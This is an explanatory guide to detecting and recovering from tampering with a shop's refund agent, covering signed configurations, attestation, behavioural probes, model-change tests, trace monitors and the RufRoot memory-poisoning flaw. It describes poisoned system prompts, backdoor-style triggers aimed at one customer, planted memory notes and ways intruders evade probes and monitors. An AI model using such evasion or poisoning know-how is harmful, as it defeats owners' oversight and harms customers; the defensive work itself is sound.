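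In A2A, a protocol Google introduced for agents that work with other organisations' agents, each agent publishes an agent card with its name, address and skills, and the publisher can sign the card. Before the courier's agent talks to the refund agent, it can check the signature to confirm that the card came from the shop. But the card doesn't contain the system prompt, so the signature would still be valid after an intruder removed the proof-of-purchase check from the prompt.

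### Hardware attestation

Hardware attestation goes further than a signature because it provides evidence about the program running now. Some processors have a trusted execution environment, a protected area that the rest of the computer can't read or alter. The processor computes a digest of the program in that area and signs it with a key built into the chip. A customer can check the signature and compare the digest with the expected one. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) notes that this works even though the customer can't inspect the machine directly, and that cloud providers already sell such environments as "confidential computing".

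This could answer the shop's earlier question to its provider about whether the program now running matches the settings on the screen. It would also close a gap in ordinary logins. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) points out that an agent can present valid credentials while running a compromised model.

An attestation covers only what the chip measured. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) warns that an agent in an attested environment can still silently acquire new tools, and that such environments are mostly unavailable for models that customers reach over the internet. If the chip measured only the program that runs the agent, the attestation would show that the shop was using genuine software, but that software would still load whatever prompt an intruder had left in the database. The measurement has to include the configuration, or the attested program has to check the signed manifest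 before it starts the agent.

Omega, a research system for running agents in the cloud, takes the first approach. Its report covers the agent's code, models, policy and user input, according to *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025). To save time, Omega reuses earlier measurements and computes only those for new components. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) describes how the agent includes the resulting identity in its messages to other agents, so that they can check it before accepting work from that agent.

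### A test of attested agents

Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, measured how much a configuration check helps. They simulated organisations whose agents send each other requests. Before an agent acted, a program outside the model compared the agent's model, one tool and a digest of its system prompt with the approved versions. They ran each attack 75 times, with three repetitions of five variations on each of five models.

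| Attack | Stopped without the check | Stopped with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody swaps the model | 0% | 100% |
| Somebody tampers with a tool | 81% | 100% |
| Somebody replaces the system prompt | 27% | 100% |

The right-hand column is expected, because a changed prompt always has a different digest. The 27% is more informative because it shows how often attacks failed when nothing checked the prompt. They failed only if the model refused to follow the prompt, and in nearly three quarters of trials it didn't refuse. All the system's checks together, including those on identity and permissions, took about 174 microseconds per request, or 0.07 seconds a day for the refund agent's 400 daily requests.

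The simulation is much simpler than a real platform. Its checks ran in the same process as the agents and did not measure the machine or the software underneath, so its results don't cover an intruder who controls the server. The check also ran only when a request first arrived, so if the first agent passed work to a second, the second was not checked. The check identified the tool by its function name and source file, so a refund tool whose limit had been raised from $200 to $2,000 would presumably have passed.

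### An intruder on the checked server

The checker shouldn't run on the server it checks, because an intruder there could replace it with a program that always reports a match. A checker on another machine is safer, but it still has to get the configuration from the platform, and an intruder in full control could make the platform return the approved configuration while the agent runs on a different one. If the database is on a separate machine, the checker can read it directly, which makes this deception harder.

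Stored settings can also be correct while the runtime is not, as after a Rogue Agent attack on Google's Dialogflow. Checking those settings against a manifest of digests would not have revealed the attack, because every digest would have matched.

The shop can get closer to the runtime by checking the text the model receives. On Bedrock, the optional logs of prompts and replies contain this text. For its own n8n server, the shop could send all model calls through a gateway, a separate machine that forwards them and computes a digest of the system prompt in each one. Prompts often include the date or the customer's name, so the digest should cover only the fixed part. Checking the prompt would reveal a last-minute swap, but not a program that changed the reply after the model wrote it, as the Rogue Agent attack could do. The gateway would also have access to every conversation, like the hidden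 server in AgentSmith, and would need its own entry in the inventory.

### Content that is supposed to change

Some of what an agent reads is meant to change often. Order records change by the minute, and the agent adds notes to its memory after many of its conversations, so a digest of either would be out of date before the next check.

For order records, the manifest can pin the source instead of the content. It would list the database's address, the query that the tool runs and the permissions of the tool's login. This check would not detect a false record in the correct database.

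The shop could check each change to the agent's memory. *The Cognitive Continuity Test* (2026) develops a method for this, in which a verifier examines signed changes to an agent's state. Its published benchmark ran 18,000 verifications, all on valid changes, so it measures the method's overhead but not how well it detects attacks. More simply, the shop could have a separate program record which conversation produced each note and reject any note that didn't come from one. This would catch a note that an intruder wrote directly to the memory store, as Zenity's researchers did on AgentCore, but it would still accept a note that a customer had talked the agent into writing.

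Documents that change every week fall in between. If the support managers update the refund policy often, the release account could sign new versions automatically as long as certain values stay within limits, such as a return window between 14 and 60 days. A version outside those limits would wait for a person to review it.

### Harmful changes that somebody approved

Signature checks don't catch a configuration that was already bad when it was signed. The line that xAI's reviewers missed in February 2025 would have gone into a signed manifest with the rest of Grok's prompt, and every later check would have confirmed that it was there.

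*Signed but Not Safe* (2026) tested signature checks on agents that passed each other signed lists of a task's requirements. When the researchers changed a single byte after signing, the check detected the change in all 900 cases. When they interfered before signing, all 129 lists passed, and a stronger type of signature made no difference.

Checking the agent's actions can also help. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) describes AEGIS, which attests whether the observed actions of agents on supercomputers stay within limits derived from their authorised jobs. For the refund agent, one such limit could be that no refund exceeds the price of the order. A $2,000 refund on a $40 order would break that limit even if somebody had approved and signed the higher ceiling.

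## Testing a live agent for changed behaviour

Even when every digest matches, the agent can behave differently if somebody has altered the runtime or the code behind an outside tool, or if the model provider has switched versions. The shop therefore has to check what its agent does, because it can't rely on customers to notice a change the way X users did with Grok.

The shop can send the agent fixed test requests, known as probes, and check the results. It can also compare a large sample of the agent's outputs with an older sample, and watch which tools the agent calls, in what order and with what values.

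### Probes for the refund agent

The best probes sit just on either side of a rule, where a small change to the rule changes the answer.

| Probe | Approved outcome | Change it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| A $60 return on day 29, with proof of purchase | Pays $60 | A shorter return window |
| The same return on day 31 | Refuses | A longer return window |
| A claim for $201 | Doesn't pay | A higher ceiling |
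| A $60 claim without proof of purchase | Asks for proof | A missing check in the system prompt |
| A complaint that mentions an injury | Passes it to staff | Altered flow logic |

*RADE* (2026), a paper on deploying language models safely, suggests comparing two versions of a system by measuring the share of test requests whose outcome differs between them. An outcome might be answering, refusing or authorising an action. If 3 of the shop's 150 probes end differently from last week, the measure is 2%. That doesn't prove there is a fault, but the shop can read those three conversations to check.

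The measure misses any change that doesn't alter the type of outcome. If an agent pays $80 on a $60 return, the outcome still counts as "paid". The shop should also record the amount, the recipient and every tool call.

Probes have to reach the agent by the same route as customers' messages, or they may test a different version of it. Testing payments with a dummy service is safe, but it would hide a change to the real one. The shop could instead place small orders from its own test accounts and let the agent refund them to the shop's own card.

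An intruder who recognises the probes can also make the agent answer them normally. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes the same weakness in tests of model services, where a provider could spot the monitoring queries and give consistent answers only to those. The shop should vary the names, wording and timing of its probes, and keep the list of test accounts off the platform.

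### The chance that probes catch a change

Suppose a change affects a share p of requests, and the shop draws its probes at random from the same mix. One probe misses the change with probability 1 − p. If the probes are independent, all n of them miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one probe catches it is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Share of requests affected | Affected customers, at 400 requests a day | Chance that 150 probes catch it | Probes needed for a 95% chance |
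|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8 a day | 95% | About 150 |
| 0.5% | 2 a day | 53% | About 600 |
| 0.1% | 2 every 5 days | 14% | About 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 1 every 25 days | 1.5% | About 30,000 |

The last row is impractical for a small company, because 30,000 probes are as many requests as the agent handles in 75 days.

Even these figures are optimistic, because the formula assumes that an affected request goes wrong every time. If it goes wrong only half the time, a change that affects 2% of requests behaves like one that affects 1%, and the chance of catching it falls from 95% to 78%. The formula also assumes that the shop recognises every wrong result and that each probe is drawn independently. If the shop sends the same 150 probes every night and none of them is of the affected kind, repeating them won't reveal the change.

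An intruder chooses which requests to target. Someone who wants money from one shop might add a rule that applies only to claims from a single email address, which no general probe will contain. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* describes a similar limit for backdoors hidden in a model. The model doesn't behave unusually until the trigger appears, and even then, a monitor that hasn't been given the trigger can't tell the response from intended behaviour.

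For rare cases, a program outside the platform that checks every real payment, for example against the order's price, serves the shop better than more probes because it works whatever condition the intruder has chosen. It would miss a refund that appears valid, such as one for a parcel that a tampered tool falsely reports as late, unless it also gets the courier's own records.

### How far a poisoned prompt reaches

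The size of p depends on what the intruder writes. In *System Prompt Poisoning*, Guo and Cai (2025) altered system prompts in several ways and tested them on five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. The tasks included rating the emotion in a sentence, spotting spam and finding flaws in code.

The models followed blunt instructions on every task, whether the prompt told them to lower every score by 0.3 or said that the code contained no vulnerabilities. A change like this affects nearly all requests, so a handful of probes would detect it.

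Guo and Cai also planted false examples, such as a cheerful sentence about a sunny day with a very low score. These mainly affected requests that resembled the examples, but the effect spread further in long conversations, where the model could also draw on its own earlier answers. In a third version, the examples reached the right answer by faulty reasoning. This most harmed models that answer without reasoning first, and had little effect on the smallest reasoning model.

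Guo and Cai grade each attack as highly, partly or not effective instead of giving success rates. The models they tested are now old. Newer models may resist some of these prompts, but probably not a line that looks like ordinary business policy.

The false examples are the more worrying result for a tester. An intruder could add two worked examples to the refund agent's prompt in which it approves claims for damaged headphones without a photo. The prompt would contain no new stated rule, and probes about shoes would still pass. The shop should therefore test all its product types, with a disproportionate number of probes for the expensive ones.

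### False alarms

Language models can answer the same question differently each time. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) calls this baseline drift and argues that one has to measure it before judging whether anything reduces it. The shop can measure it by running every probe 20 times on the day it approves a configuration, and can then reword any probe that gives mixed results.

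Some variation will remain. If each probe fails by chance 1% of the time, the probability of at least one false alarm in a run of 150 is 1 − 0.99¹⁵⁰, or about 78%. A team that gets a false alarm on most nights will soon stop reading the alerts. Checks on real decisions have the same problem. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of decisions, the refund agent's 400 decisions a day will produce about four false alarms, or 28 a week.

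The shop could wait until at least five probes fail in one run before raising the alarm. Without tampering, that many fail in about 1.8% of runs. But the chance of catching a change that affects 2% of requests drops from 95% to about 46%, because such a change makes only three probes fail on average.

Repeating each failed probe works much better. If the alarm goes off only when the same probe fails twice, chance failures trigger it in about 1.5% of runs, or once in 67 nights. A real change that affects the request every time will make the probe fail again, so the shop still has a 95% chance of detecting it. The 1.5% figure assumes that chance failures are independent, but an ambiguous probe may fail both times for the same innocent reason. Repetition also makes erratic changes harder to detect, since a probe that fails half the time fails twice in a row only a quarter of the time.

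Frequent testing adds false alarms of its own. An hourly test with a 5% false-alarm rate gives more than one a day. Statisticians have developed tests that stay valid however often someone looks at the result, and *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) applies one to new versions of a model. The test works like a gambler who bets that the failure rate is too high. After n results, the gambler's wealth is

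Wₙ = (1 + λ(Z₁ − δ)) × … × (1 + λ(Zₙ − δ)).

In a simple version for the shop, Z is 1 if a probe fails and 0 if it passes, δ is the failure rate the shop tolerates, and λ is the size of the bet. With δ = 0.01 and λ = 2, each pass multiplies the wealth by 0.98 and each failure multiplies it by 2.98. At a true failure rate of 1%, the gambler breaks even on average. The shop raises the alarm when the wealth reaches 20 times the starting amount. If the failure rate never exceeds 1%, the chance of ever raising the alarm is at most 5%, even if the shop checks the wealth after every probe.

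If the failure rate rises to 10%, the alarm typically comes after about 33 probes. At 3%, it takes about 230, so the alarm would come on the second night. The shop doesn't have to start afresh each night because, as *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) explains, evidence from different times can be multiplied together and remain valid.

Nobody has settled how many test runs are enough for a language model. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a study of how to govern model updates, uses intuitive thresholds in its tests and lists calibrating them as an open problem.

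### Detecting a silent change of model

Much of the research on changed behaviour tests whether a company is still serving the same model. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) treated this as a comparison of two samples. They asked models to continue 25 snippets from Wikipedia and collected an average of 10 continuations of each. They measured how often two texts had the same word or word fragment in the same position. If texts from the two sources match each other less often than texts from the same source do, the models probably differ.

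In simulations with a 5% false-alarm rate, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting changes such as compressing the model to save money. Gao and colleagues then tried it on 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven gave outputs that differed from those of Meta's released model. Each check cost less than a dollar.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), however, found that the test's chance of detecting compression stayed below 20% on smaller models. The same model's outputs could also differ noticeably between a reputable provider and another host just because they ran different software. A difference in outputs is therefore weak evidence of cheating, and even weaker evidence of an intruder.

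Later methods are far cheaper, so a company can run them every hour. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent services the single letter "x" and recorded the probabilities the model gave to possible first words of its reply. They monitored 189 services for over four months and found 37 suspected changes. To avoid false alarms, they counted a change only if the signal rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. Hourly monitoring would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, against $146 for the 2024 test. But only 23% of the services they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return these probabilities.

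Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, removed that requirement. They look for inputs for which a model is almost equally likely to start its answer with either of two words. Even a tiny change to the model makes one of the two words stop appearing. They monitored 53 live services for 23 days, taking three samples a day of up to five such inputs, and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model. The other seven have no such confirmation.

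The newest test also covers the effect of changed instructions, which matters more for redirection. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask a service to choose from a short list of options, such as numbers or colours. Models pick some options more often than others, and the pattern of choices works as a fingerprint. The researchers ask five such questions 50 times each and compare the counts with a stored fingerprint. For the four models they examined most closely, the test gave the right verdict more than 99.5% of the time, at $0.003 to $0.048 per check.

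They then kept the model the same and changed its system prompt or settings. Some small changes often triggered the test, while others rarely did. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, at least 69% of checks still passed after each minor change. With larger changes, such as a new persona, GPT-6 Sol failed every check, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 and DeepSeek Flash still passed every check in some configurations. So the test can detect an edited prompt, but not reliably. For example, adding a sentence about refunds may well not change which colour a model names as its favourite. The test also can't distinguish an edited prompt from a swapped model.

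### Comparing the agent with a clean copy

The shop needs a similar comparison on its own kind of request. *Don't Change My View* (2025) describes a method by Levin and colleagues called Prompt Detective, which tests whether a service still uses a known system prompt. For the refund agent, it would work like this:

1. Build a clean copy of the agent from the approved manifest, in a separate account.
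2. Send the same customer questions several times to the live agent and to the copy.
3. Convert each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measure how far apart the two groups are on average.
4. Mix the replies together, split them at random into two new groups and measure again. Repeat this many times.

If only 1 random split in 1,000 gives a gap as large as the real one, chance is a poor explanation. The comparison should detect a prompt that changes the agent's replies in general, but, like the probes, it would miss a rule that applies only to one email address.

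The shop can also compare totals over time, but small changes take a while to show. Suppose the agent normally approves 280 of 400 requests a day, or 70%, and an intruder makes it approve one request in twenty without checking. That affects 20 requests a day, but the agent would have approved 14 of them anyway, so approvals rise by only six. Chance moves the daily total up or down by about nine, which hides the change. Over 30 days, the extra approvals add up to 180, while chance moves the total by only about 50. By then the rise is clear, provided nothing else has changed.

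### Watching tool calls and their order

*Agent-Native Applications* (2026) notes that a compromised agent may keep producing plausible routine outputs while it makes an unusual series of tool calls. A trace is the record of an agent's tool calls, with their inputs and results. A typical trace for the refund agent would show an order lookup, a customer lookup, a payment and an email.

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that learns from normal traces which tools follow which, and under what conditions. It then checks whether each new trace follows a normal sequence and whether its steps are consistent with those conditions. If the refund agent paid before looking up the order, the first check would flag it. If the agent looked up the order, found that the parcel had arrived on time and still paid a refund for late delivery, the sequence would be normal, but the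 second check should catch the inconsistency.

The system was tested on two simulated agents, one that directs patients to hospital departments and one that files purchase requests. The test data for each agent consisted of 1,300 normal traces and 300 abnormal ones. With DeepSeek-V3 as the underlying model, the system caught 96% of the abnormal traces for the hospital agent and 93% for the purchasing agent. Judging by the published scores, it also wrongly flagged about 3% of normal traces for the hospital agent and 7% for the purchasing agent.

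In a later trial on a real system, testers at a technology company attacked an agent that searches software for vulnerabilities. In one attack, a hidden instruction made the agent write its report before it had finished verifying the results. TraceAegis caught 132 of the 140 attacks (94%) that disrupted the agent's usual sequence of steps. This is good evidence that the method works outside a simulation, though the attackers were colleagues and the agent followed a fixed five-step routine. The normal behaviour of an agent with a freer choice of steps would be harder to learn.

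The usefulness of such a detector depends on how common tampering is. Suppose it catches 96% of tampered runs and wrongly flags 3.3% of normal ones. If one of the refund agent's 400 daily runs is tampered with, the shop gets about 13 false alarms and one real one. *StepShield* (2026), a collection of traces from coding agents, includes a test set in which 8.1% of the traces are rogue. At that rate, the shop would get about 31 real alarms and 12 false ones a day. If the shop hasn't been attacked, all its alarms are false.

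Some detectors do far worse. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) cites one that flagged 66.7% of harmless activity, which would mean about 267 false alarms a day for the refund agent. It also notes that TraceAegis needs labelled examples for each kind of task, so the shop would have to prepare its own.

*SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) maps which agents and tools contact each other and uses a language model to monitor the traffic for suspicious routes. In one case study, an email assistant's classifier sent a malicious email to the reply writer instead of the summariser. The monitor flagged both that attack and an attempt to extract calendar details. In the other, it traced an attack on Microsoft's Magentic-One, a general-purpose team of agents, in which harmful code was disguised as a request for a summary. These cases show that the approach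 can work, but they don't measure how often it does. The paper also acknowledges that the monitor, being a language model, can make mistakes or be misled by hostile input.

More recent work tries to make the alarms more informative. *TrajAD* (2026) aims to identify the step at which a run went wrong, so an investigator wouldn't have to read the whole trace. *OpenClawBench* (2026) trains a fairly small model to label unusual runs with categories such as weak evidence and ignored errors. These are ordinary failings as often as signs of an attack, so the shop would still have to find out why the agent started ignoring errors.

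Traps can produce fewer false alarms. *AgentShield* (2026) gives an agent fake tools and planted credentials that it has no legitimate reason to use, along with lists of permitted values for its real tools. The paper tests this against prompt injection, but the idea also applies to a compromised platform. The refund agent could have a fake tool described as exporting all customer records, and its email tool could accept only the address on the order. An intruder on the platform can read the list of tools, but may not know which one is the trap.

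All these methods depend on an accurate trace. SentinelAgent assumes that the monitor and the underlying servers are uncompromised, but the owner of a captured platform can't assume this. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) separates records that the runtime produces from those that the agent reports about itself, and considers how each trace is protected against modification. TraceAegis takes its traces from a gateway between the agent and its tools. This is safer if the gateway runs on another machine, but the gateway still records only the call and the tool's response, not what the tool does in between.

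### Tampering or ordinary drift

Most changes in behaviour have innocent causes. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) lists new model versions, edited prompts and updated documents, all of which can change a product without a visible change to its code. In the log-probability study, Chauvin and colleagues found 0.86 suspected changes per service per year. A shop that watches its model closely should expect an unexplained change about once a year and should not assume an intruder each time.

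Faults at the provider can also look like selective tampering. According to Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone detected them, and at their peak affected 16% of requests to one model.

The clean copy is the best way to separate these causes because it uses the same model but a different configuration store and runtime.

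| Likely cause | Live agent's probes | Clean copy's probes | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody edited the configuration | Fail | Pass | A digest that differs, with no matching approval |
| Somebody altered the runtime or a tool's code | Fail | Pass | Matching settings, but odd entries in payment, mail or network logs |
| The provider changed the model | Fail | Fail | A shift in a direct test of the model, or a notice from the provider |
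| Customers changed their behaviour | Pass | Pass | A different mix of requests |

The copy has to be separate from the live agent, because if both call the same courier's tool, a change to that tool will affect both and look like a model update. The copy also starts without the live agent's memory, so a difference between them may come from a planted note or a legitimate one. An intruder may also strike in the same week as a model update, so the shop should compare the two agents with each other as well as with last month's results.

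A change in the agent's behaviour can be hard to distinguish from a change in customers' behaviour by totals alone. Suppose the refund agent approves 90% of claims with a receipt and 40% of claims without one. On a normal day it gets 240 claims with a receipt and 160 without, and approves 280 in all. After the holidays, 300 of the 400 claims come with a receipt, and approvals rise to 310 although the agent treats each kind of claim as before. An intruder could produce the same total on a normal day by raising approvals for claims without a receipt from 64 to 94, but this would raise the approval rate for those claims from 40% to 59%. The shop should therefore track the approval rate for each kind of claim separately.

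Asking the provider may not reveal whether the model changed. *Test Before You Deploy* notes that companies serving models rarely disclose version identifiers or detailed updates. When Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues asked four providers about suspected changes, two didn't reply and two said they couldn't share details. The shop will probably have to decide from its own records whether to treat a failed probe as a break-in.

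## Recovering after suspected tampering

A failed probe or an unexplained change in a digest is enough reason to pause the agent, even if the shop can't yet tell whether anyone broke in. A pause only delays some refunds, while an agent left running with a raised ceiling could cost the shop tens of thousands of dollars.

Official advice also favours caution. In May 2026, security agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, including the Australian Signals Directorate, jointly released *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. Its main instruction, quoted in TinyFish's *Five Eyes to Enterprises*, is to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". According to New Business, Britain's cybersecurity agency adds that a company's incident plans should cover agents that fail, are misused or can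 no longer be controlled.

### The order of work

CISA's *Federal Government Cybersecurity Incident and Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2024) put containment first, then removal of the intruder and recovery. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, follows the same sequence in its *AI Incident Response* (2026). RockCyber's *AI Incident Response Playbook* reports that the group also sees a gap in the usual approach, which assumes a break-in, whereas an attacker may only have to ask a chatbot the right questions. Capturing a platform usually involves a break-in, so the usual sequence fits fairly well, but it needs extra steps for the agent's memory and past decisions.

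For the refund agent on the shop's own n8n server, the work would go like this:

1. Stop or limit the agent's actions. The shop unpublishes the agent and has the payment service block its key, which works even if an intruder controls n8n.
2. Preserve evidence. The shop copies the server's disk and working memory, the configuration, the agent's memory store and the records of its runs.
3. Remove the intruder's access. The shop cuts the server off from the network, closes the accounts and login sessions that the intruder used, and identifies the way in.
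4. Replace credentials. The shop cancels every key the server could read and creates new ones on a computer the intruder hasn't touched.
5. Rebuild the platform on a new machine, using the official patched release.
6. Restore the configuration that matches the last signed manifest.
7. Inspect the memory and knowledge sources before the agent reads them again.
8. Run the probes, and reopen only if they pass.

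If the shop put new keys on the old server, an intruder still there could copy them. If it restored the prompt before rebuilding the server, a hidden program could alter it again. If it ran the probes before inspecting the agent's memory, the agent might pass them and then read a planted note the next morning.

Stopping the agent can destroy evidence. Roval AI's *When an AI agent causes harm* describes repairing the agent first as the most common mistake, because restarting it or clearing its context erases what an investigator needs. The shop should therefore disconnect the server but leave it switched on until someone has copied its working memory. If customer data is leaving the server and nobody can cut the connection, the shop should switch the server off, even though this erases any memory not yet copied.

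Isolating one agent may also be difficult. A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* lists this among the risks of complex, highly connected systems. jcmunera.pages.dev's *Joint agency AI guidance*, a blogger's interpretation of the same guidance, concludes that a company must be able to cancel an agent's identity at once in every system it can log in to. The shop's inventory already lists those systems.

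### Which credentials to replace

One master key decrypts everything stored on the n8n server, so the shop has to replace all 14 credentials, not just the refund agent's three, and give the new server a new master key. The shop should first replace the credentials that can move money, then those that can edit agents or read customer records. The advertising account's credential can wait until the afternoon.

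Changing a password doesn't always end the sessions opened with it, so the shop has to cancel those separately. It should also look for credentials that the intruder created. If the intruder added an n8n account or a second key to the payment service, replacing the original 14 credentials would leave that access in place.

### Keeping a reduced service running

The shop can keep serving customers during the repair, as long as the reduced service doesn't depend on anything the intruder may control. If the server is suspect, the shop has to close the chat window as well as remove the payment tool, because the agent could otherwise still ask customers for their passwords, as one did in Varonis' Dialogflow demonstration.

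Staff could take requests through a form on another system. At five minutes each, 400 requests a day would take about 33 hours of work, or just over four full shifts. If the clean copy that the shop built for comparing behaviour collected the details, and staff needed only two minutes to approve each payment, the work would fall to about 13 hours. The shop would first have to make sure that the copy doesn't have the flaw that let the intruder in.

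Leaving the original agent online without its payment tool is reasonable only when there is good evidence that the problem is limited to one setting. For example, an audit log kept in a separate account might show that an employee edited the prompt through the normal screen and that no other changes were made.

How much service to keep running also depends on how much harm a delay would cause. A refund can usually wait two days, but an agent that passes urgent messages to a hospital's doctors needs a staffed replacement within minutes, which the hospital should have arranged in advance.

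A reduced service is also useful while the agent returns to normal operation. Tech Jack Solutions (2026) advises against restoring an agent's full autonomy until the company has confirmed that its permissions are narrow and tested its logging from end to end. The shop could have staff approve every payment on the first day, then let the agent pay up to $50 without approval for a week.

### Ruflo and memory that outlasts the patch

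Ruflo, formerly Claude Flow, is open-source software for coordinating teams of agents that work with Claude Code and Codex. Noma, the company that found AgentSmith, discovered a flaw in Ruflo and named it RufRoot. According to NIST's *CVE-2026-59726 Detail* (2026), the flaw affects the default installation of versions before 3.16.3. Its CVSS score is 10.

An outsider needed only to reach the server over the network. Ruflo's agents call their tools through a component called the MCP Bridge, which did not ask for a login. It gave access to 233 tools, including ones for running commands, managing agents and storing memories, according to SecurityWeek's *Critical Ruflo Flaw Lets Attackers Spawn Rogue AI Swarms*. An outsider could use them to do the following:

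- read stored conversations and the owner's keys for AI services
- start new agents at the owner's expense
- change records in Ruflo's database
- write to AgentDB, a store of learned patterns that shapes what agents produce in later sessions.

Noma reported the flaw on June 30, 2026, and Ruflo released a fix within 24 hours, according to SC Media's *Maximum severity vulnerability in Ruflo AI platform allows memory tampering* (2026). By default, the fixed version accepts connections only from the same machine and disables the command tool. An owner who opens it to the network has to require a login. Ruflo published its advisory on July 1. Noma's report, *RufRoot: The MCP Bridge Vulnerability That Turns Agents Into Rogue Admins*, followed on July 29, so owners who relied on the press learned of the flaw four weeks after the advisory.

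Installing the fix did not repair an altered memory. An update replaces the program but keeps the data in AgentDB, since otherwise every upgrade would wipe what the agents had learned. The patched program therefore still reads any planted entry. Ruflo's advisory, quoted by Mote in *RufRoot Exposed the Hidden AI Agent Attack Surface*, warns that "a patched redeploy alone does NOT undo poisoning".

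In *RufRoot*, Callahan (2026) describes a demonstration in which Noma planted a false compliance policy instructing the AI to include an attacker-controlled web address in every deployment script it wrote. (A deployment script is a program that installs other software.) Deleting the policy would keep the address out of new scripts, but the old scripts would still contain it. The owner therefore has to check the agents' output as well as their memory.

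According to Ruflo's advisory, owners who may have been exposed should close the open ports, replace their AI keys, check the database for tampering and remove poisoned entries from AgentDB. Noma also recommends using a clean image to rebuild the containers, the packages in which Ruflo's programs run.

Cleaning the memory is the hardest of these. Mote, writing for the security-testing company Synack, points out that an agent may have summarised a planted instruction, duplicated it or merged it into another entry, and a search for the original wording would miss those versions. If nobody can establish that the memory is sound, Mote would prefer a clean rebuild, but argues that rebuilding a whole system can't become the normal response to every doubt. Wiping the refund agent's memory would do little harm, because at worst some customers would have to explain again that a parcel went missing.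 An agent with a year of notes on a company's software would lose much more.

No one is known to have exploited RufRoot outside research. On July 9, CISA's assessment in MITRE's *CVE-2026-59726* (2026) recorded no exploitation, but this was 20 days before Noma published its report. Action1's *CVE-2026-59726* likewise says that nobody has reported a verified attack. This is only mild reassurance for anyone whose server was open to the internet, because an intruder could have erased some of the traces, and a false entry in an agent's memory doesn't cause an outage that would prompt the owner to investigate.

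### Finding the last trustworthy state

The last trustworthy state is the latest one that the shop can confirm from records the intruder couldn't change. Suppose the shop compares its configuration with the manifest only before each release, and afterwards assembles these records:

| Date | Record kept outside the platform | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| June 1, 09:00 | Manifest check | Every listed part matches |
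| June 4, 09:00 | Login records | Someone logs in as a developer from an unknown address |
| June 9, 09:00 | Payment records | The first refund with no matching order |
| June 13, 09:00 | Manifest check | The system prompt has changed, and the shop pauses the agent |

The shop should review every decision since the June 1 check, which covers 12 days and 4,800 decisions. Starting at the strange login would cover only 9 days and 3,600 decisions, and starting at the first strange refund would cover only 4 days and 1,600. Either could miss altered decisions, because the intruder may have got in earlier by a route that left no record, and the first altered decision may have been a refusal rather than a refund.

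That check covers only what the manifest lists, which leaves out the agent's memory and any hidden programs on the server. If the server had a flaw that became public on May 5, an intruder could have planted a note in the memory at any time since then. The shop can therefore restore the prompt and tools it approved for June 1, but it should take the memory from a backup made before May 5 and the software from n8n's official release. If the shop finds a planted note from May, it also has to review the decisions that relied on the note.

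The Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* (2026) recommends backups that are recent, tested and protected from modification and deletion. After tampering, the most recent backup may contain the intruder's changes, so the shop needs to keep older ones too.

### Reviewing 4,800 decisions

The shop first needs a complete list of the decisions. The platform's records may have gaps, so the shop can check them against the payment service, which lists the refunds, and the mail server, which also has the refusals. If n8n shows 4,750 runs and the mail server shows 4,800 replies, the 50 replies without a recorded run deserve attention first.

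Staff can then read a random sample. Call a decision altered if it differs from what the approved agent would have decided. By the same formula as for probes, a random sample of 300 contains no altered decision with a probability of about (1 − p)³⁰⁰, where p is the share altered. If staff find none, the 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%.

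If 48 or more of the 4,800 decisions (1%) were altered, a sample of 300 would include none of them less than 5% of the time. (The exact limit for drawing from a batch of 4,800 is slightly lower, at 46.) A clean sample therefore doesn't rule out tampering, because it could miss a smaller number of altered decisions. At the $200 ceiling, 48 bad refunds could cost $9,600, and at $2,000, $96,000.

The calculation assumes that the list is complete, that every decision on it was equally likely to be sampled, and that reviewers recognise every altered decision. If reviewers recognise only 80% of them, the upper limit rises to about 60 decisions. Reviewers will recognise more if they have the courier's and the payment service's records as well as the agent's conversation, because the conversation may repeat a false result from a tampered tool.

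A random sample is poor at finding a change aimed at particular customers. If an intruder made the agent approve three false claims from one email address, a sample of 300 would miss all three about 82% of the time. The shop therefore also needs a targeted review. The best lead is the altered prompt itself, if the shop preserved a copy, because it may name the customers or products concerned. A program can also search all 4,800 decisions for these signs:

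- refunds above the ceiling or above the price of the order
- refunds to a card other than the one that paid
- late-delivery refunds where the courier's own records show the parcel on time
- several approved claims from one customer or address
- refusals of claims that met the published policy.

The last group is easy to overlook because a refusal leaves no payment in the accounts, and the customer may have given up.

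The shop could also run all 4,800 requests through the rebuilt agent, with a dummy payment service and the order records as they stood at the time, and compare its decisions with the original ones. This would catch a rule that applies to a single email address, provided the rebuilt agent decides that customer's claims correctly. If the two agents differ by chance on 2% of requests, staff would have 96 conversations to read in addition to any altered ones.

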